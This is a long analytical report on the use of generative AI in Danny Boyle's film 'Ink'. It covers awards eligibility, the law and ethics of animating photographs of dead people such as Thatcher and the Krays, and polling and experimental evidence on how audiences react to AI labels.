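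Their protection would have to concern the work itself, such as a right to notice, retraining or a minimum crew. American crews gained a little of this in 2024, when their union, IATSE, agreed with the studios that employers could not make workers write AI prompts if doing so displaced colleagues covered by the contract. The agreement wouldn't help a freelancer in London, or stop a producer from giving the mouse to another company.

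American directors have done better. In June 2026 the Directors Guild put a deal to its members that it said establishes directors' control over AI-generated footage and includes training paid for by employers (DGA, 2026). A director with that control can refuse an AI mouse that a studio wants, but can also insist on one that the effects team doesn't want, so it doesn't protect the effects team's jobs.

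### What the Oscars allow

The 99th Academy Awards, in March 2027, are for films released during 2026. "Ink" opens in selected US cinemas on 11 December, so it can compete if the release meets the eligibility conditions and the film was entered by the final deadline of 12 November. On 1 May, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2026) announced three changes concerning AI in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars*. Acting roles must appear in the film's legal billing and be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be human-authored. The Academy may also ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and who its human authors were.

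The ban reported in headlines applies only to AI actors and AI-written scripts. For everything else, the Academy has kept a more permissive rule, which Bertelsen (2026) quotes in *Making Sense of the New Oscars Rules*. AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters should consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. The rule does not limit AI use by seconds, shots or cost. Binns and Thomas (2026) explain in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that the Academy has left that judgement to its voters.

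| Category | What the AI rules mean for "Ink" |
|---|---|
| Acting | O'Connell, Pearce and Foy remain eligible. An AI Thatcher could not be nominated, but her presence doesn't affect their chances under the rules. |
| Adapted screenplay | Graham's script is eligible if he wrote it. His play opened in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, though the rule applies to the screenplay. |
| Visual effects | AI shots are allowed. Voters would have to judge how much of the work was human. |
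| Cinematography, editing and design | The film remains eligible, and nearly all of it came from ordinary filming. |
| Picture and director | Voters may consider the AI, but 30 seconds would be a weak reason to doubt that people made the film. |

Visual effects is the only category in which the mice could matter much. If "Ink" reached the final round, any Academy member who wanted to vote would have to watch its three-minute reel of shots before and after the effects work. But the effects team would presumably choose its best material and could leave out the mice entirely.

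The Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* forbids public communications that disparage the techniques used in any film. The campaign regulations apply to Academy members, film companies and people directly associated with eligible films, and they cover shares and comments on social media. The Academy's list of changes for the 99th Oscars doesn't mention dropping this rule. If it still applies, a member who works in effects could vote against "Ink" because of the AI mice but might face a penalty for disparaging them online.

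### BAFTA and the festivals

BAFTA, which gives Britain's main film awards, updated its rules in July 2026. According to BAFTA (2026), the awards honour what people achieve in creating a film, whichever tools they use. Like the Academy, BAFTA may ask how a film used generative AI and how much humans were involved. "Ink" has a human director, a human writer and 30 seconds of AI images, so it shouldn't have trouble with that rule.

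BAFTA requires films to open in UK cinemas between 1 January 2026 and 19 February 2027. "Ink" qualifies, but it opens on 8 January 2027, the day after BAFTA publishes its longlists, so members have to judge it on BAFTA's own viewing site before the British public can see it in cinemas. To compete for best film, "Ink" also needs more than 50 commercial screenings a day for a week, or the equivalent of 350 in total.

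Venice, Telluride and Toronto all showed the film. Reports of the screenings don't mention any festival rule about AI, but the festivals may have had rules that journalists didn't ask about.

### Who has to be told?

The duties to disclose AI in these rules run mainly between companies, unions and awards bodies:

- A Netflix production has to tell Netflix.
- A producer who wants to use a Synthetic under the American actors' contract has to tell SAG-AFTRA. When asking to scan an actor, the producer must have a business reason but doesn't automatically have to reveal it.
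- A film-maker may have to answer questions from the Academy or BAFTA, neither of which promises to publish the answers.

The notice in the end credits of "Ink", as GamesRadar+ described it, therefore goes further than these rules normally require. The production may have included it by choice, or because a contract or the software licence required it. BAFTA would see it without asking, because entrants must submit their opening and closing credits. Any broader right for audiences to know would have to come from the law on labelling AI content.

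## Is it lawful and right to animate photographs of dead people?

Film-makers can lawfully animate a photograph of Margaret Thatcher or the Kray twins in Britain, and probably in the United States, if the photograph's copyright owner agrees. The families have almost no legal say. In the European Union, the production probably also has to disclose the animation to viewers. Whether it is right depends mostly on what the software makes the dead person do and whether viewers can tell that the footage is artificial.

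Ronnie Kray died in 1995, Reggie in 2000 and Thatcher in 2013. None of the coverage of "Ink" reports an objection from an estate, a relative or a photographer. The film raises the question of what film-makers owe the dead, but this is not a documented part of the backlash.

### Britain protects the photograph, not the face

English law gives nobody a general right to control pictures of their own face. In 2015 the singer Rihanna won a claim for "passing off" against Topshop, a clothing chain that had printed her photograph on a T-shirt, but only because shoppers were likely to think she had approved it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the UK government accepts in its March 2026 *report on copyright and artificial intelligence* that copyright and performers' rights are inadequate against AI replicas, though passing off may help well-known artists. Passing off would hardly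 help Thatcher's estate, since few viewers would believe she had endorsed a film made 13 years after her death.

*AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, a guide by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, describes the remaining protection as a "patchwork of existing civil rights". Most of it ends when a person dies. Nobody can sue for libel on behalf of a dead person, so a film could show an AI Thatcher confessing to taking bribes, and her children would have no claim unless it also damaged their own reputations. The Data Protection Act 2018 covers only information about living people. It might protect a living police officer standing behind Thatcher in the picture, but it has a broad exemption for artistic work.

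Copyright in a photograph normally lasts until 70 years after the photographer's death. If the photographer died in 1980, it runs until the end of 2050. Older ownership rules apply to pictures taken before August 1989. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the first owner was whoever owned the roll of film, or whoever commissioned and paid for the picture. The Krays enjoyed being photographed, so their heirs may own the copyright in a few portraits. If so, the heirs could refuse permission as copyright owners, though not as relatives.

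The production needs permission because it has to copy the photograph, both to scan it and to show it in the film. British law gives writers and composers a separate right to control adaptations of their work, but not photographers. A generated frame therefore infringes copyright only if it copies a substantial part of the original, such as the lighting, framing and pose. The opening frame clearly does, but a frame four seconds later, in which Thatcher has turned away and smiled, copies less. This difference rarely matters in practice, because the production has to copy the photograph to generate any of the later frames.

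A licence to show a photograph may not cover animating it. Crowther's review of "Ink" mentions Getty images. Getty's standard licence lets customers crop news photographs and improve their technical quality, but it forbids other alterations and restricts use with AI. Film productions can negotiate their own terms, and the makers of "Ink" presumably did if they used Getty pictures.

The animated clip also has its own copyright. According to the UK government's report, a film's producer gets this protection regardless of human creativity, even if an AI system generated the film. The makers of "Ink" could therefore stop others from copying their AI Thatcher, even though her family couldn't have stopped them from making it. The report also notes that no British regulator enforces copyright, so a photographer who recognises one of their pictures in the film would have to complain or sue.

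### A consultation that is running late

Parliament may eventually change the law. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended new protection against unauthorised digital replicas, as Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026) reports. The same month, the government promised a consultation, and Wiggin lists a new "digital replica or personality right" among the consultation's options. It was due in the summer, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

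The consultation didn't start then. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask the minister for a date. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked what had become of a taskforce on labelling AI content, which was due to produce an interim report in the autumn. On 30 November the culture department was still promising to open the consultation before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

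That day Equity publicised an open letter demanding personality rights. *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (Bryant, 2026) reports more than 6,000 signatories. Equity wants performers to own a right in their likeness that they can license for agreed uses and periods. It also wants everyone, including politicians, to be able to object to unauthorised replicas. The law firm Mills & Reeve is campaigning for similar legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026).

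Neither campaign, as reported, explains what should happen after a person dies. A law that covered Thatcher would need to specify how long her protection lasts and who exercises it. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, outlined a bill for 9 September that would require consent for digital copies of people. It would probably leave out the dead, because its possible exemptions cover research and "deceased individuals".

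### The Americas

Netflix will show "Ink" in the United States and Latin America. No US federal law gives families control over replicas of the dead in films, so the rules depend on the state. The proposed NO FAKES Act would give families that control under federal law, and the head of the talent agency CAA was still urging Congress to pass it in November 2026, according to Inquisitr.

California protects the likeness of a famous person for 70 years after death. Since January 2025, anyone who puts a digital replica of such a person in a film without the heirs' consent may owe them at least $10,000. The statute exempts satire, fleeting appearances, and portrayals of people as themselves in historical works, even partly fictional ones. But the exemption for historical works doesn't apply if the replica was intended to create the false impression that it was an authentic recording, and did so.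 An AI Thatcher shown next to real archive film is closer to that than an actress playing her would be. The notice in the end credits would help the production's case, because a company trying to deceive viewers would be unlikely to disclose its use of AI there.

Thatcher's family probably couldn't use the Californian law anyway. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Princess Diana's estate against Franklin Mint, which had sold Diana dolls and plates. The judges applied the law of Britain, Diana's home country, which recognised no such right after death. Thatcher and the Krays were also based in England. New York's protection lasts 40 years and explicitly covers only people who had their permanent home in the state when they died.

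Brazil gives relatives more rights. Its Civil Code allows a dead person's spouse, parents or descendants to act to protect the person's image. However, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that biographies, including filmed ones, don't need the family's permission. That ruling would help "Ink", although it was about telling people's life stories, not AI-generated footage.

### The European duty to disclose

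Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who makes a deepfake with AI in their professional work to disclose that it is artificial. The EU postponed several other parts of the Act and gave developers of existing tools a few more months to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it didn't postpone this requirement. Netflix has no European rights to "Ink", so the requirement matters for the releases StudioCanal arranges.

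The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The mice hardly qualify, since they don't resemble any particular mouse. It is less clear whether a dead prime minister is an "existing" person. A court would probably include her, because the rule is meant to stop people from mistaking fabricated content for real recordings, and they can do that just as easily when the person shown is dead.

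Artistic or fictional works evidently get a lighter rule. Their makers must disclose that the work contains AI content, but in a way that doesn't spoil it, so the film wouldn't need a caption over its images of Thatcher. The Act also requires the disclosure by the time viewers are first exposed to the content. A notice in the end credits arguably comes too late, while a line at the start would meet the deadline without interrupting the film.

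"Ink" premiered in Venice a month after the duty began on 2 August, and the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people inside it see the results. But the production may well have made the shots before that date, and it is debatable whether a later screening brings them under the rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, though a fine near that is very unlikely for a few seconds of film.

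### One photograph, made to smile

Suppose a newspaper's staff photographer took a picture of Thatcher outside 10 Downing Street in May 1979, and the newspaper still owns the copyright. She is looking seriously at the camera, and a police officer stands behind her. An artist uses an image-to-video model to make her turn her head and smile for four seconds. The film containing this clip plays in cinemas in London and Paris and on Netflix in California.

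| Person or company | Does the production need their permission? |
|---|---|
| The newspaper | Yes. It can refuse, charge a fee or allow only the still picture. |
| The photographer | Usually not in Britain, if the newspaper agrees. French law gives photographers a stronger right to object to changes. |
| Thatcher's heirs | Not in Britain, and probably not in California. |
| The police officer | Probably not, because of the exemption for artistic work. |
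| The AI developer | Only through the software's terms of use, which may restrict images of real people. |

The London cinema doesn't have to label the shot as made with AI. California doesn't require a label for this shot either, though a clear one would make it harder to argue that the film presented the clip as real. For the Paris screening, the production should disclose the use of AI before or during the shot.

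British law treats the animation mainly as a use of property that belongs to the photographer or their employer. The newspaper can therefore stop an animation that makes the dead person smile, but the family can't.

### What an actor doesn't do

Actors have always played the dead, often unkindly. Shakespeare made Richard III a murderous schemer about a century after the king died. Actors can treat the living just as harshly. In "The Iron Lady" (2011), Meryl Streep played Thatcher living with dementia while Thatcher was alive and had it. David Cameron, then prime minister, publicly asked why the film had to come out then. The kidnapping scenes in "Ink" could easily hurt Muriel McKay's family, who never recovered her body, more than a smiling Thatcher would hurt her relatives.

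So AI differs from acting in what the picture is evidence of, and isn't necessarily crueller. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera, whatever the photographer believes. If Thatcher frowned while the photographer thought she was smiling, the photograph would still show a frown, whereas a painter with the same mistaken belief would paint a smile.

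When Meryl Streep plays Thatcher, viewers know that the smile is Streep's. In an AI-animated photograph of Thatcher, the face in the opening frame is her own, but the smile comes from footage of other people and from the random noise that the model started with. Viewers can't tell which parts of the moving image come from her.

Editing can also change what a smile means. If the film cuts from The Sun's support for Thatcher in 1979 to the animated photograph, the smile suggests that she was pleased, which is roughly true. If it cut instead from "Gotcha", the paper's 1982 headline about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser, which killed 323 people, the same four-second clip would make her seem to enjoy their deaths. An editor can do this with real footage too, but only if the person was filmed smiling.

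In 2021 the magazine Vice published colourised portraits of prisoners from Tuol Sleng, where the Khmer Rouge tortured Cambodians and sent thousands to their deaths. The artist, Matt Loughrey, had added smiles to some of the faces. Cambodia's culture ministry condemned the pictures and Vice removed them. The case shows how much harm a small change of expression can do when the original is part of the historical record, though Thatcher outside Downing Street is a very different subject from a prisoner awaiting death.

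### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Neither Thatcher nor the Krays could consent to the shots. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be harmed. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some interests, such as a good reputation, survive a person's death, and that damaging them can harm the person, just as a betrayal can harm someone who never finds out about it. Ernest Partridge had argued in 1981 that an interest can't exist without someone to have it, so the dead can't be harmed. He still thought people should respect the wishes of the dead, partly because the living want their own wishes respected after they die.

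Both views imply that film-makers have some duty to the dead, but neither shows that film-makers need a dead person's consent. Streep also played Thatcher without her consent. Adrienne de Ruiter offers a more useful test in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021). She considers deepfakes morally suspect but not inherently wrong, and judges them by whether the person portrayed would object, whether they deceive viewers and what their maker intended.

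Thatcher would probably not have minded smiling in a sequence about The Sun. The paper had helped her win, and its editor received a knighthood in 1980, while she was prime minister. The Krays posed for the photographer David Bailey and enjoyed being famous, so they might have been delighted. But the relatives of George Cornell and Jack McVitie, the men they were convicted of murdering, might object strongly to a shot that made the twins look glamorous. De Ruiter's first question is about the person in the picture, but other people may have a better reason to complain.

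Relatives sometimes influence how the dead are depicted even when no law gives them that right. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its Sora app from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones. This seems reasonable for an app that lets millions of people make videos of King doing anything. Giving heirs a veto over historical films would be much riskier, especially over films about politicians, because a family could block a critical portrayal.

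### Loose clips in the archive

An AI clip can cause more confusion after it leaves the film. If somebody posts the four seconds of Thatcher online, the end credits don't go with them. The effects team may have matched the clip to genuine news film, so a researcher in 2040 looking for pictures of her could easily think it was real.

Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings keep people honest because others can check their statements against the recordings, and that deepfakes weaken this check. Joshua Habgood-Coote replied in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that people have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and that trust in pictures has always depended on the habits of those who make and handle them. He is probably right that a few animated photographs won't destroy trust in archives, but if trust depends on these habits,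 film-makers have a reason to keep good ones. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, recommended in 2024 that productions tell audiences about AI material and keep internal records of it. A drama could do the same without much trouble.

### What "respectfully" could require

Boyle has not explained how his condition of using AI respectfully applies to the dead, and his assurances about actors concern the living.

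Animating an old photograph respectfully would require the copyright owner's permission for the animation itself. The movement should also be limited. An artist can study newsreels of Thatcher and reject any animation in which she moves unlike herself. Making a dead person speak invented words would need a much better reason than making them blink. When the genealogy company MyHeritage launched a tool for animating family portraits in 2021, it left out speech to prevent abuse. No review of "Ink" describes an AI figure talking, so the film seems to have avoided invented speech too.

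Respect might also mean writing to close relatives before the premiere, without giving them a veto. No coverage mentions whether the production did this. Viewers deserve to know about the AI before they see the pictures, and "Ink" does less well here because its notice reportedly comes after them. Netflix could still mention the animated photographs in the film's online description before 8 January.

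## Do viewers and awards voters hold AI use against a film?

At least two critics didn't notice the AI shots in "Ink" while watching it and only learned about them afterward. The critic at One Mann's Movies listed the AI among the film's negatives but still gave it four stars. The other critic, Zee, thought the film was "really, really good" as the end credits rolled, but felt "complicated" about it by the end of the Toronto question session. Zee called Boyle's use of AI "heartbreaking" because Zee had always found his small budgets and unorthodox methods inspiring.

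Viewers seem to have mixed reactions to AI in films. In polls, most people accept AI for visual effects but reject it as a replacement for actors or writers. In several experiments, people responded less warmly to the same work when it had an AI label, though the drop was smaller when a person had done most of the work. There is much less evidence about what audiences do when a real film is in cinemas, and very little about awards voters.

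Many people enjoy AI images without knowing it, including people who dislike AI art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named their favourite. AI had generated 26 of the pictures, so random choices would have favoured an AI picture 52% of the time. Among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% picked an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those most favourable to it. In every group, between a third and two fifths of people picked a favourite that they believed was human-made but was AI-generated.

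People who chose a picture as their favourite were more likely to think a human had made it, and this held for all 50 pictures. They may have taken quality as a sign of a human artist, or enjoyed the picture more because they believed a human had made it. Chen found the same pattern in an earlier experiment on poetry, where 230 people rated each poem before judging who wrote it. That order makes the first explanation a little more likely, although readers could have guessed who wrote a poem before they rated it.

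The people in the picture test were looking for AI, which someone watching "Ink" usually isn't.

### What people tell pollsters

The most useful poll is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), which surveyed 1,106 adult US citizens between 2 and 5 October 2025. YouGov asked whether it was acceptable for film-makers to use "artificial intelligence (AI)" in 15 different ways. The table gives the percentages who answered "acceptable" and "unacceptable", in that order. The rest weren't sure.

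| Use of AI | All | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61 / 21 | 49 / 32 | 55 / 23 | 64 / 20 | 74 / 11 |
| Making an actor look younger | 38 / 40 | 46 / 36 | 38 / 33 | 38 / 43 | 31 / 47 |
| Writing the script | 25 / 57 | 19 / 67 | 25 / 54 | 28 / 56 | 25 / 55 |
| Playing a role that a human actor would normally play | 18 / 65 | 11 / 76 | 22 / 56 | 20 / 65 | 17 / 67 |
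| Re-creating dead actors | 18 / 59 | 23 / 61 | 24 / 49 | 13 / 62 | 13 / 64 |

Boyle's description of AI as part of the "VFX toolbox" puts his shots in the category that Americans accept most readily after translating subtitles. That seems fair for the mice, but less clearly so for the animated photographs. YouGov didn't ask about old photographs. Its closest question was about dead actors, which only 18% found acceptable, but Thatcher was a politician, and giving a dead star a new role is a much bigger step than making a photograph blink.

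The 61% also calls for caution because "generating visual effects" is a broad phrase. A respondent who pictured an exploding spaceship may not have considered whether artists or a model made it. Acceptance fell to 33% when YouGov asked about using AI to generate all of a film's visuals and sound from a human-written script.

Boyle said that what matters is what 20-year-olds think, but young adults are the age group least accepting of AI effects. More of them still accepted such effects than rejected them. YouGov gives a margin of error of four points for the whole sample. With similar weighting, it would be about eight points for the 282 people under 30 and nine for the 218 people aged 65 or over. The 25-point gap between these two groups on visual effects is too big to be due to chance, but the six-point gap on scripts could easily be.

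Young people were more willing than the oldest group to let film-makers use AI to make an actor look younger, so they don't simply dislike the technology more. This use may bother them less because it keeps the actor in the film, but the pollsters didn't ask for reasons.

Other surveys found a similar ranking. In Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays*, more people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI visual effects and AI sound effects, the latter by 11 percentage points. Respondents were most uneasy about replacing actors with digital replicas or invented performers, and about a third were indifferent to AI across all uses. UK viewers surveyed by YouGov were most comfortable with AI in supporting jobs such as subtitling, and least comfortable with it generating actors or the core elements of a programme.

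Another survey, reported by Advanced Television, found that respondents were most uncomfortable when AI blurs the line between real and artificial content. A moving image of Thatcher among archive clips might do that, while a generated mouse hardly does. These findings therefore support Boyle's use of AI for the mice more than for the photographs.

The 2026 evidence on younger viewers is more mixed. The research firm NRG collected data for *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026), an article on Generation Z, people born between roughly 1997 and 2012. According to a Russian summary, Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, nearly two thirds of Gen Z respondents thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI. But 39% expressed some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than in the two previous generations, and they were open to AI in effects and colour correction.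 The summary doesn't give the sample size or exact questions, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Young people were the most interested in AI films in one poll and the least accepting of AI effects in another. The polls asked different questions, and someone can be curious about a film while disapproving of how it was made. NRG's Kevin Tran described the generation as more wary than not.

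Christopher Nolan, the director and president of the Directors Guild, thinks Gen Z's rejection of AI proves that the technology has come at the wrong time for film (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*). The polls support his view on AI actors and scripts, but not on effects, on which young people are divided.

The next generation of viewers may also see AI differently from today's 20-year-olds. *How are young people redefining modern filmmaking?* (Stevenson, 2026), a student newspaper article, cites research from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 27.4% of 19-year-olds associated the rise of AI with "doom", while 44.2% of children aged 10 to 13 found it fascinating. The two figures count different answers, and both are about AI in general, so they don't measure how much the groups disagree about its use in films. The children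 may also change their minds when they start looking for jobs.

Polls like these measure what people say they would do. In YouGov's American poll, 53% said an AI-generated character would make them less interested in a live-action film, and 41% thought they could spot one, including 61% of those under 30. People may be overconfident about that, and it is easier to tell a pollster that you would avoid a film than to refuse when your friends want to see it.

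### The same work with a different label

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School ran two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, for *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026). The Instagram profiles they showed participants were identical except for a label, which described the images as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated.

Sørensen gives the size of the effects in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the business school. For posts meant to stir feelings, such as a travel influencer's sunset, the "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points and the "AI-enhanced" label by about 24. For factual posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points. In both cases, the penalty was roughly half as large when AI had only improved somebody's work.

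The researchers also varied when people saw the label. If participants saw an emotional post before learning that AI had enhanced it, the drop was about 13 points smaller. A late label made no difference when AI had generated the whole post. Wessel suggested that people may feel misled then, but can still see a human contribution in an enhanced post.

"Ink" resembles an AI-enhanced post because people made nearly all of it and the AI notice reportedly comes in the end credits. Based on these results, viewers who learn about the AI from the credits should mind it less than viewers who hear about it beforehand. That would help Boyle, but it also gives film-makers a reason to delay disclosing AI use, which some people would want to know about before buying a ticket.

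However, viewers may judge the shot rather than the whole film, and an AI model made nearly all of the moving image of Thatcher. Someone who took it for archive footage and later learned it was AI-generated might react more like the people who discovered that a whole post was. The experiments can't show whether cinema audiences would judge the shot or the film.

*Made with AI* (2025) is closer to film because it used data from the video app TikTok. It combines an analysis of what users did after the app introduced AI labels with six preregistered experiments. The labels reduced engagement because viewers took them as a sign that the creator had made less effort, and so felt less of a personal connection. Concerns about quality or manipulation did not explain the drop. The drop was smaller when a label indicated more effort.

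That could explain Zee's disappointment. Zee admired Boyle partly for his inventiveness with limited means, and an AI shot may look like a director avoiding hard work. If so, Boyle's figure of 30 seconds was not very reassuring, because it described how little AI he had used, not how much work he and his artists had done. It might have been more reassuring to describe an artist studying newsreels and rejecting 40 bad versions, if that had happened.

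Labels don't always reduce people's interest. The research company MediaScience tested AI disclosures on video adverts and found that they didn't harm the adverts' performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Adverts with a text label for the first three seconds scored 46 on memory, compared with 36 for the unlabelled version. This is commercial research whose findings suit advertisers, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the TikTok results. Few people feel attached to whoever made an advert, so they are less likely to be disappointed when they learn that AI helped.

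Asked when AI most needed a label, 60% of respondents in the same study chose generated humans and 46% chose generated animals. Many people may therefore want to know about the mice too.

Only one of these experiments dealt with films. In *The reel deal?* (Crosby and McKenzie, 2025), 500 people in the United States rated AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, director, cast, genre, age rating and running time. The researchers told half of them that AI had produced the ideas. The two groups gave similar ratings for how much they expected to enjoy the films and how likely they were to watch them.

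This is encouraging for film-makers, but a pitch contains no AI images, and these pitches named directors and actors, which suggested that people would make the film. With about 250 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small penalty. Crosby and McKenzie concluded only that audiences may accept limited AI involvement in developing films.

None of these studies showed people a feature film. Participants in the Instagram experiments saw a label on the material they were judging, but viewers of "Ink" may never read the notice. Watching a film in a cinema or on Netflix is also quite different from deciding whether to like a post. The 24-point drop therefore shouldn't be applied directly to the film's audience scores.

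The most likely result for "Ink" is that AI use will have a small average effect on viewers' opinions, with large differences between viewers. Those who neither notice the AI nor hear about it can't hold it against the film. Many others will hear about it and keep watching, but a few, like Zee, will care a great deal. This prediction is based on rather distant evidence. The Reality Bending Lab, a psychology research group, has designed a closer test, using clips from human-made silent films labelled as either AI-generated or human-made. The participants include media professionals as well as ordinary viewers, so the test is also relevant to awards voters.

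### What happened to earlier films

"Late Night with the Devil" is the closest precedent in scale. This Australian horror film, released in US cinemas in March 2024, takes the form of a 1970s talk show. Its directors, Cameron and Colin Cairnes, disclosed that they had used AI for three still images, which appear briefly between parts of the show. Variety VIP+ reports that the film then faced a boycott. It still took about $2.8 million in its first weekend, a record opening for its American distributor, IFC Films.

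The boycott clearly didn't make the film fail, but the opening figure doesn't show that the boycott had no effect. The film might have taken $3 million without the row, or the publicity might have attracted more people than the boycott kept away.

"The Brutalist" is the best-known case involving awards. Its editor, Dávid Jancsó, said in an interview that he had used AI software to improve the Hungarian pronunciation of the lead actors, Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones. The interview caused an argument in January 2025, shortly before the Oscar nominations. Crosby and McKenzie's *Generative AI use won't stop films from winning an Oscar* notes that the film received ten nominations and won three Oscars, including best actor for Brody.

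The ten nominations are weak evidence that voters didn't mind the AI use, because nomination voting closed on 17 January, before most of the coverage appeared. The final vote is better evidence. It took place in February, when anyone following the awards had probably heard about the software, and voters still honoured the performance it had altered. The film lost best picture and best director to "Anora", but it could have lost both without any AI, so the losses don't show that voters objected to the software.

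"Emilia Pérez" had also used AI voice cloning in post-production. It had the most nominations that year, 13, but won only two Oscars. Before the final vote, journalists had found offensive old social media posts by its star, Karla Sofía Gascón, and the film's campaign collapsed. The posts gave voters a much more obvious reason to turn against the film than the voice cloning did.

Less visible uses of AI have attracted very little hostility. "Dune: Part Two" won the 2025 visual effects Oscar after using machine learning to help give its desert people blue eyes. Binns and Thomas describe this as a minor enhancement that audiences don't immediately notice. The makers of "Everything Everywhere All at Once" used AI software to cut figures out of their backgrounds, and Duke University suggests that the film largely escaped scrutiny because of its timing. It came out in March 2022, eight months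 before ChatGPT, and later won best picture. In both films, the software mostly worked on footage of real actors, so neither is a close match for an animated photograph.

In 2026 Eli Roth's horror film "Ice Cream Man" got a much rougher reception. Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, told Cheng that he saw it in August and recognised generative AI when the film switched to an animated segment. He found it "really off-putting". Roth admitted to using AI in some scenes, and people attacked him on social media.

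Rampe noticed the AI while watching, but Zee needed a reminder. The difference may lie in the viewers, but people also have more reason to look closely at the pictures in an animated segment of a live-action film than at a mouse in a busy newsroom. Many people were angry with Roth, but the row doesn't show how many tickets he lost, because people who never meant to see the film could join in.

A film made mainly with AI might be a clearer test of demand for AI cinema. "Gods Don't Give Gifts", a science-fiction film, was due in US cinemas on 4 December 2026, and Фильм Про suggested that its ticket sales would show whether young people will pay for such films. The sales would not necessarily show whether they will accept a few AI shots in a film like "Ink", which has Jack O'Connell in the cast.

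These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of AI. No version of "The Brutalist" was released without the software, so there is nothing to compare its results with. The list also favours successful films. Journalists have more reason to write about AI in an Oscar contender than in a little-known film, and a small film that lost its audience over an AI dispute might never appear on the list.

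A distributor could test fairly cheaply whether viewers hold AI use against a film. It could invite 600 people to previews of the same film, tell a random half about the AI beforehand, and compare the two halves' ratings. Netflix could run a larger test by showing a notice about the AI to a random selection of subscribers and checking whether they finish the film as often as other subscribers do. Either result would apply only to one film and one use of AI.

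### Where "Ink" stands in the awards season

Boyle had joked that he was certain "Ink" was "not a Venice opening film", according to Hudson in *Danny Boyle's Ink*. It opened the festival in competition, so it was eligible for prizes. The coverage of "Ink" up to early December mentions no award or nomination, at Venice or since, though that doesn't prove it has received none.

The most important decisions, BAFTA's longlists and the Academy's nominations, will come out in January 2027. The Academy lets voters decide how much AI matters, though its president, Lynette Howell Taylor, has said that humans "have to be at the centre of the creative process".

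The polls covered the general public, and awards voters may think differently because they work in the business. A visual effects artist who has lost bookings could be harsher on the mice than an ordinary viewer, while one who uses the same software every day might not care. Oscar ballots are secret and voters don't have to give reasons, so if "Ink" does badly, the results alone won't show whether the cause was the AI, the two critics who found the film shallow, or the strength of its rivals.
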